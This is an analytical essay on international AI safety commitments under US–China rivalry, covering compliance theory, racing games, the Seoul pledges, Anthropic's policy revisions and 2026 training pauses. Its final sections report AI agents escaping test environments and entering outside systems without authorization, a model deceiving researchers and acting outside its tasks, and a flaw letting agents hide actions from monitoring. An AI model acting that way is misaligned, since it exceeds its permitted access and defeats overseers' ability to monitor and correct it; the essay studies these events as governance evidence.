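# Prospects for international AI safety commitments amid US–China competition

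## Kinds of commitment and what would make one bind a developer

International AI safety commitments are promises by governments and companies about how they will build, test or hold back advanced artificial intelligence. Most made since 2023 are voluntary, so a signatory that breaks one faces no legal penalty. They concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few developers, mostly American or Chinese, that train them. The US and China see each other as rivals in AI, so the prospects for stronger commitments depend a good deal on what each expects the other to do.

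*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts how twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration raising concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. They signed it in November 2023 at the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba train the models, and their executives decide when a training run starts, how large it is and whether a worrying test result stops it. A declaration signed by governments changes none of those decisions until somebody turns it into a rule or an instruction that reaches the company.

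### Four routes to a training decision

A summit declaration changes what a developer does only if several further steps follow. A government must turn the text into a budget, an agency or a bill, the agency must get access to developers, and a developer must change its plans because of what the agency finds. Nothing obliges anyone to take these steps. The Bletchley summit led to about half of them. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, in the same month, and the United States followed with a similar body inside NIST, its standards agency. By the Seoul summit of May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of such institutes. Roussel and colleagues take this build-up as a sign that fear of losing control of AI now drives state policy. It does show concern, but an institute that tests a model can only report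 what it finds unless a law gives somebody the power to stop the training.

In a company pledge, a developer's executives make a promise and its staff write it into a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a risk threshold. Testers then measure the model, and managers decide how to respond. The Seoul commitments of 2024 are the best-known example. There are few steps between the promise and the decision, but the same company makes the promise, judges whether it has kept it, and can rewrite it when a rival pulls ahead.

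A treaty creates legal duties for states and binds companies only indirectly. Governments negotiate and ratify it, each passes a domestic law, a regulator applies that law to the developers in its territory, and the other parties watch for cheating. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) define "hard" legalization as precise, legally binding obligations that delegate some authority to a third party, and they emphasize that states and firms often prefer something softer on one or more of these counts. A treaty that sets a vague duty and gives no third party authority to interpret or enforce it could therefore constrain a developer less than a precise, non-binding pledge would.

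The fourth instrument is a domestic law that reaches foreign firms. A legislature makes compliance a condition of selling in its market, which binds any foreign developer that wants to sell there, whatever its own government thinks. The European Union's AI Act works this way. The advantage is that no rival power needs to consent. But a developer can avoid the law by staying out of the market or keeping its most capable model for internal use.

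### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to any of these instruments:

1. Who signed?
2. What act does the commitment require?
3. Who can check whether the signatory has done it?
4. What does a breach cost?
5. Did behaviour change, compared with what would have happened anyway?

The history of oil tankers shows how much the middle three matter. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but it had little success, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 negotiators agreed on a new convention that required owners to fit separate ballast tanks. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks cost owners money and took up cargo space. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point to the penalty. A port could turn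 away or detain a ship that lacked the certificate, and one day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. Compliance was also easier to check, because an inspector could see a tank in harbour, whereas nobody was watching discharges in mid-ocean.

The fifth question is the hard one, because it asks about a world that nobody can observe.

### Why high compliance can mean little

Downs and colleagues were arguing against what they call the managerial school, a group of scholars that includes Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young. The managerialists had found that states generally keep their agreements, and that enforcement has little to do with it. In their view, states that break an agreement usually do so because its text is ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to comply, or because of social or economic changes outside their control. They recommend consultation, assistance and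 more transparency in response.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but reject the inference drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who has cut spending on music. She attends concerts in her own district and a rival one, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both, although her orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, so high compliance may only mean that they picked agreements they could keep without effort.

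The remedy is to measure an agreement's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, some celebrated agreements look shallow. The SALT interim agreement of 1972, the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol required came before states had ratified it.

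Deeper commitments also need stronger enforcement, as Downs and colleagues show in a model of two states that start with tariffs of 100 percent. Each gains if both cut tariffs, and each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if the victim of cheating retaliates for two periods, but even endless retaliation cannot support a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general pattern matters for AI. A promise to stop training a more capable model would need much more enforcement than a promise to publish a safety policy, which needs little.

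The START agreement is one awkward case for this argument. It cut the nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system whose behaviour would have served as the baseline no longer existed. That is a fair answer, but it also shows that judgments of an agreement's depth depend heavily on the baseline chosen. The same will be true of any claim that an AI company would have run its safety tests anyway.

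Defenders of shallow agreements reply that such agreements can deepen. The ozone regime is their best example. It began with the Vienna Convention, a framework that let governments start talking while the science was unsettled. The Montreal Protocol followed as a supplement. A UNFCCC document on types of legal instrument notes that amendments agreed in London and Copenhagen then changed the protocol's text directly. Goals without much legal force may also affect policy. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) start from a dataset of nearly 700 environmental agreements and identify six mechanisms by which an aspirational target might do so.

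The history of world trade supports both camps. Its rules began modestly and grew stricter over the decades, but so did the penalties for breaking them. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, members used authorized sanctions only once, while its successor, the World Trade Organization, approves retaliation unless every member objects. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a working paper on the two trade regimes, explores whether a body that decides by consensus becomes less able to deepen cooperation as it admits more states. A declaration signed by dozens of countries may therefore lead to stricter commitments or be as far as they go, and the way to tell is to see whether the next text is stricter than the last.

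### A game with two states

Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, because such changes can remove the temptation to cheat. A simple game is the easiest way to see whether this applies to AI.

Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), starts from the premise that no authority can make and enforce international law. A policy that benefits a state if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not, so states can end up worse off than necessary even when all of them want to preserve the status quo. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing in AI. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell shows what one state gets.

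| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 5 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by showing restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not help, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing.

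Now suppose that a lone racer runs a serious risk of building something it cannot control, and that this danger cuts the value of racing alone from 5 to 2. A state now prefers restraint if it expects restraint (3 against 2), but still prefers to race if it expects a race (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so each state's choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to the other side restraining itself. Restraint is worth 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*), or 3*p*. Racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, or *p* ≥ ½. A state that thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to hold back will therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

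The second game has the structure of a story Jervis takes from Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. The conditions for cooperation in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* correspond to entries in the table: cooperation is more likely when each side gains little from exploiting the other (the 5), when it loses little from being exploited (the 0), when it gains a lot from mutual cooperation (the 3), when it loses a lot from mutual conflict (the 1), and when it expects the other to cooperate (*p*).

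Which of the two games describes the race depends on whether the winner could control the AI it had built. Someone who thinks it could would put the payoff for winning at 5, while someone who expects the winner to lose control along with everybody else would put it at 2 or less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma because it treats domination by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a prospective one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, the second game, because the assumptions that make winning look decisive also make the race extremely dangerous.

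In most of the formal models, danger can change states' incentives to race, but the models differ on when it does. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race or pause, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make mutual racing the only stable outcome when a catastrophe is less than about 0.76 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 0.76 and roughly 2.2, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above 2.2, each state pauses whatever the other does. That last result relies on the generous assumption that a state that pauses while its rival races still wins almost a third of the time. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which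 has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His model assumes the race is already under way, and its main result can be derived from the table above. If the rival is racing and there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe that causes everyone a loss of *D*, a state that joins the race has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*) × 1 − *qD*, and a state that holds back has one of (1 − *q*) × 0 − *qD*. The difference is 1 − *q*, which doesn't depend on *D*, so a larger catastrophe deters nobody. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, had found that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins.

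The cancellation works only if *q* is the same whether one state races or two, so it fails if a second racer leads both to cut corners. If the risk is 20 percent with one racer and 30 percent with two, joining the race gains 0.7 and adds 0.1 × *D* in expected damage, so holding back is better once *D* exceeds 7.

A developer's incentive to slow down also depends on whether it is ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible when the most capable model gets ahead of safety research, which advances at its own steady pace. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are possible. At high risk, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader can gain by slowing for a while even if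 its rival never slows. The leader's restraint reduces the danger because its model is the most capable, whereas a follower's restraint has no such effect, at least until it catches up.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a commitment has to carry a penalty. A penalty of 3 for racing while the other side holds back would cut the payoff from 5 to 2 and produce the second game, with its 50 percent threshold. In the second game, neither side is tempted to race alone, but each needs a reason to believe the other. Being able to see what the rival is training could provide much of that reason, while a signature that is easy to give provides little. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, when the hazard's ceiling is also low enough, firms that can develop in secret keep holding back only if each learns of the other's advances soon enough.

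## The Seoul commitments: what companies promised in 2024 and what they did

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 represented most of the world's population and economy, Britain's government told the UK Parliament, but no company signed it. Britain and South Korea brought companies in at the Seoul summit, where sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds before the next summit, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. China did not join the ministers' statement, but a Chinese company signed the corporate commitments.

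### What the companies promised

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others, listed by country in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China), which now calls itself Z.ai. The UK government highlighted the Chinese and Emirati signatories in its announcement. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined in February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris: NVIDIA and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. This brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

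AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups the promises under three "outcomes". Under Outcome 1, on managing risk, companies promise to assess their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation, and to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. Under Outcome 2, on internal accountability, they promise to assign people and money to the work. Under Outcome 3, on openness, they promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments and what part outsiders play. Each signatory agreed to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework in time for the Paris summit.

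The strongest promise is in the fourth of the eight numbered paragraphs, where each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds. The word "develop" matters because a rule on deployment alone would let a company train any model and use it internally.

The rest of the text leaves nearly every judgment to the company. Each signatory sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", then tests its own model and decides whether its safeguards suffice. It may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. The signatories created no inspection body and agreed on no penalties. They also declared that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, provided they explain the changes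 publicly. Those paragraphs include the promise to stop, which is in paragraph IV. A company that rewrote the promise and published its reasons could therefore argue that it had kept the Seoul commitments.

The pledge also covers only frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind can say that it has no such model and that the commitments don't apply to it. This may partly explain why some companies haven't done all they promised, though signing the pledge suggests that they expected it to apply to them.

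### Who delivered

Three signatories already had the policies the pledge asked for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before Seoul. An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows eleven companies with frameworks, though xAI's was only a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve as of December 2025. By then xAI had replaced its draft, and NVIDIA, which had signed just before the deadline, had published a framework.

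| What the signatory had published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework that it first released before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| A framework that METR listed by early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| A draft at first, a finished framework later in 2025 | xAI |
| A framework, but only later in 2025 | NVIDIA |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing governance practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
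| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework within nineteen months of signing. Publication varied by nationality. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published one, as had G42, one of the two Emirati signatories. The other Emirati signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, had not, nor had any of the three Chinese signatories.

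The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test shortly after the deadline and concluded that most signatories had not met every part of the pledge. Its press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. Meta is still on METR's list because METR records whether a document exists and expressly declines to endorse its contents.

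Some of this might have happened without Seoul, because frameworks were already spreading before the summit. Anthropic (2026) claims that its own September 2023 policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. But only three companies had published frameworks by the time of the summit, and eight more had by early 2025, including xAI, which published a draft. The public deadline is the most likely reason for several of those eight, especially at companies like Amazon and Cohere that had no framework before. Later revisions are harder to credit to Seoul, because by then legal duties in the European Union and some US states gave developers another reason to write such documents.

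### How an outside panel grades the companies

Publishing a framework is easy, so its quality matters too. The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven academics and governance specialists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, reviewed evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026 and covering 37 indicators in six areas. Panelists graded the areas they knew best against an absolute standard, from A+ (4.3) to F (0), and the institute averaged their grades.

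| Company | Seoul pledge | Overall score | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed, published | 2.66 | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed, published | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, published | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | Signed, published | 1.32 | C− | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed, no framework | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | 0.87 | D− | F |
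| xAI | Signed, published | 0.65 | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Signed, no framework | 0.33 | F | F |

The lower half of the table suggests that signing makes little difference by itself. Zhipu, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, scored within a hundredth of a point of each other. Mistral signed but scored below DeepSeek, which had not. Four companies are a very small sample. The panel also gave companies without a framework a little credit for having signed relevant commitments, so the comparison is, if anything, biased in favor of the signatories.

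Even the published frameworks tend to be weakest on how a test result should lead to a decision. Their thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders can seldom tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal body for reviewing risk. The panel could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without executives' agreement. xAI has set thresholds but has no procedure linking a breach to a release decision.

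These grades deserve some caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company's people have endorsed a call for one. Panelists could weight the indicators as they saw fit. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies, and the institute had to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic, for instance, stated in a survey that it had put most of its framework into practice, but the institute could not inspect the company to verify this. Self-reporting probably makes the grades too generous, yet no company scored above a C+.

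Zhipu's record is mixed. It received a failing grade in the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, rose to a D that winter and slipped to a D− in 2026. It has a dedicated safety team and was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and nobody in the leadership of the other eight companies did. But two years after Seoul, Zhipu had still not published the framework it had promised, and the separate pledges made inside China do not substitute for it. The panel attributed much of Zhipu's grade to Chinese regulation and described the company's reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the most severe risks.

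### Anthropic's promise to stop

The promise not to train or release a dangerous model is the hardest of the Seoul commitments to keep, because it is the only one that could make a company fall behind its competitors. Anthropic's experience is the best test of this promise, because Anthropic made a similar one before the summit, later gave it up, and has explained at length why.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place if a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to give serious help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

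Anthropic says the rules led it to develop classifiers to meet the third level, ASL-3. These programs screen what users ask and what the model answers for content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that misuse by many people was more likely to result from a trick that defeats a model's safeguards than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but the change shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement when it has to meet it.

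Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and went much further. It lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. The stronger protections, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. The new version also drops the language that implied a pause whenever Anthropic could not keep risks acceptably low, as well as the safety levels for models two steps ahead.

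The rewrite also raised a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If it could, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", a document showing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that ruling out that capability was becoming harder and more subjective, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model although the policy did not require it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It also dropped the requirement to write an affirmative case, though the new Risk Reports may include some of the same information.

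In exchange, Anthropic mainly offered the Risk Reports. Every three to six months it will publish one assessing the risks from its public models and from any internal model that poses significant extra risk, and explaining its reasons for going ahead. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals it will grade itself against. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model above the new research threshold and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version.

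### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics answer

Anthropic's central argument is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones pause while the rest carry on, it says, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

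Tan's model, discussed in the previous section, assumes that one state's restraint does not change the shared danger. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that restraint by a careful developer could increase it. This is most plausible when several companies are about equally advanced, because if one stopped, the others would still reach the same capability within months. It is much less plausible for a company with a clear lead, and Anthropic still promises to delay in that case.

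Anthropic gives three further reasons. First, it had expected that crossing a capability threshold would give a company clear evidence of danger to show the world, but its models instead entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later levels may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, an American research organization, judged that its highest security level for AI models is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

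The old rules could also discourage honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered enormous costs or a pause. Williams and Freund take this concern seriously in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. They started with a rather negative view of the rewrite and ended with a more favourable one. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, in which case it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise but used an exception to proceed, which would have tempted it to understate the risk. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly.

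The critics' objections are still substantial. A pause by a leading company would have been a costly signal that the danger was real, and might have moved governments to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and proceeds anyway will not have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken theirs without adding anything in return. The critics also say that the new system leaves Anthropic "grading its own homework", and that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for it.

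One reason Williams and Freund are not more alarmed is that they had never thought a pause likely. That is a fair reading of the incentives, but the old promise still had some value. A company that kept training past its own published red line would have faced accusations of bad faith from its staff, customers and regulators. Under version 3.0, the same decision breaks no promise as long as Anthropic reports its reasoning, so a small penalty has become smaller.

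### Promises that depend on a rival

Williams and Freund show that Anthropic's promise was conditional from the start. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both exceptions were in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be firm.

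Version 3.0 turns the condition around. The old starting point was a high level of protection that a careless rival could bring down, while the new one is a lower level that careful rivals can bring up. An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has to:

- It has built, or is about to build, a model above the new research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
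- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

In a close race with even one careless competitor, neither applies. Yet a promise to stop would be worth most in a close race, which is also the situation Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy. The requirement that *every* competitor be safe covers Chinese developers too. If one with no published framework came close to the threshold, Anthropic could hardly claim strong evidence that this rival had its risks under control, so it would have no duty to wait. An American developer with a poor safety record would have the same effect. Companies that fail to publish frameworks therefore also weaken other companies' commitments, because they withhold the evidence on which those commitments depend.

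Anthropic has since softened the wording slightly. In version 3.1, of April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in version 3.4 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models make the risk unavoidable, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to press for regulation. Where that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. These requirements make it harder to go ahead quietly, but everyone who makes the decision is still part of Anthropic's own governance.

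Other leading developers have moved in the same direction. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. They judged that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". That probably blames Anthropic too much, since competitor exceptions existed well before February 2026. After these changes, each company's restraint depends to some extent on what the others do.

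The companies have in effect described their race as a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the others to. But the Seoul commitments made nobody responsible for checking whether the others were holding back.

### Testing, and the decision to train

The commitments have had more influence on testing. In the institute's index, all five companies with a published framework received at least a D− for risk assessment, and all four without one received an F. This doesn't prove that frameworks lead to testing, because companies that care about safety are more likely to do both. But a framework publicly commits a company to particular tests, and Anthropic's ASL-3 work suggests that staff can use such a commitment to get safeguards built before a launch.

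The tests have large gaps. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people do something dangerous. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer payment to some of their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after broad use inside the company. Testing that late can inform the decision about whether to release a model, but not whether to train it or let staff use it.

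No public record shows a signatory citing the Seoul promise as a reason to abandon a training run. This does not prove a breach, because it may be that no model had yet posed a risk that its developer could not mitigate. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the case it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue, had "not yet arisen". The companies that paused some of their training later that year did so after incidents with their own models. By then, four of the developers best placed to keep the promise had weakened it.

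## The pauses of 2026 and the White House accord

Developers stopped some of their work in 2026. Most of the pauses followed accidents with the developers' own models, and one shutdown followed a government order.

### Agents that got out during testing

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A UN scientific panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that one of OpenAI's agents had got into files that were not public on a statistics portal for Medicare,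 the country's public health insurance. A government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered outside systems without authorization, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

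The Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic incidents all happened before the systems reached customers, so a rule covering only model releases would not have prevented any of them. The companies at Seoul had promised to test their models before deployment, but in these incidents testing caused the harm.

### Who stopped what, and for how long

| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | What came before |
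|---|---|---|---|
| June, for 18 days | Anthropic | All use of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A US government directive |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face incident |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident |
| Several weeks, announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins by its own models during tests |
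| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |

The August dates come from the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both companies mainly held back reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, often in simulated environments. Neither post describes a halt to all training.

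OpenAI made a smaller pause for a different reason. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The framework's threshold does seem to have stopped some work, although OpenAI released the model in September.

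The September pause was the broadest. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had got some access to the internet through a mistake in how its environment was configured. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September.

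OpenAI announced on 23 October that the pause was over, three weeks after it had ended. OpenAI had decided for itself that the repairs were good enough. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI systems, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

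The pause also did not stop OpenAI from releasing two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the same days, judging by the dates in Gangwar (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped Astra, its next flagship, because in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, acted outside its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

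OpenAI's shelving of an expected release is the best evidence among the stoppages that testing can change a company's plans, because OpenAI was competing for business customers and nobody had ordered it to stop. The setback was modest, though. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 was in effect the replacement, customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned.

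Even in a race, a company had reason to stop, because these incidents, unlike the shared catastrophe in Tan's model, did part of their damage to the company that caused them. The company had to notify the victims, and it could expect lawsuits and stricter regulation if it carried on as before. A company near the front may also lose little by slowing briefly, as Fudenberg and Koh found for a leader when the risk is high.

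Neither reason would sustain a long pause. In September, OpenAI was concerned about whether it could contain its models during training, and it resumed training once it had repaired the containment. It did not ask whether the next model would be too capable to build. A limit on development would require a decision on that question, and it would have to hold even while the company had incentives to keep building.

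### What a government order did in June

The US government had already shown a faster way to make a company stop. In June it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reported a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models to all users for 18 days.

The order was a deep intervention by the measure that Downs and colleagues proposed, because Anthropic would hardly have withdrawn two products from all its customers without it. Anthropic also didn't wait to see what its competitors would do, although their models stayed on sale. A directive removes the choice that makes the race a dilemma, at least for the company that receives it.

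The government aimed the order at foreign users, but it affected everyone. Biometric Update notes that the case raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it. The order restricted access to finished models, which outsiders can observe, but a company that secretly continued a training run would be harder to catch. Washington can give such orders only to companies under its jurisdiction, so the same method would not work on a developer in China.

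### Asking for a limit that nobody will adopt alone

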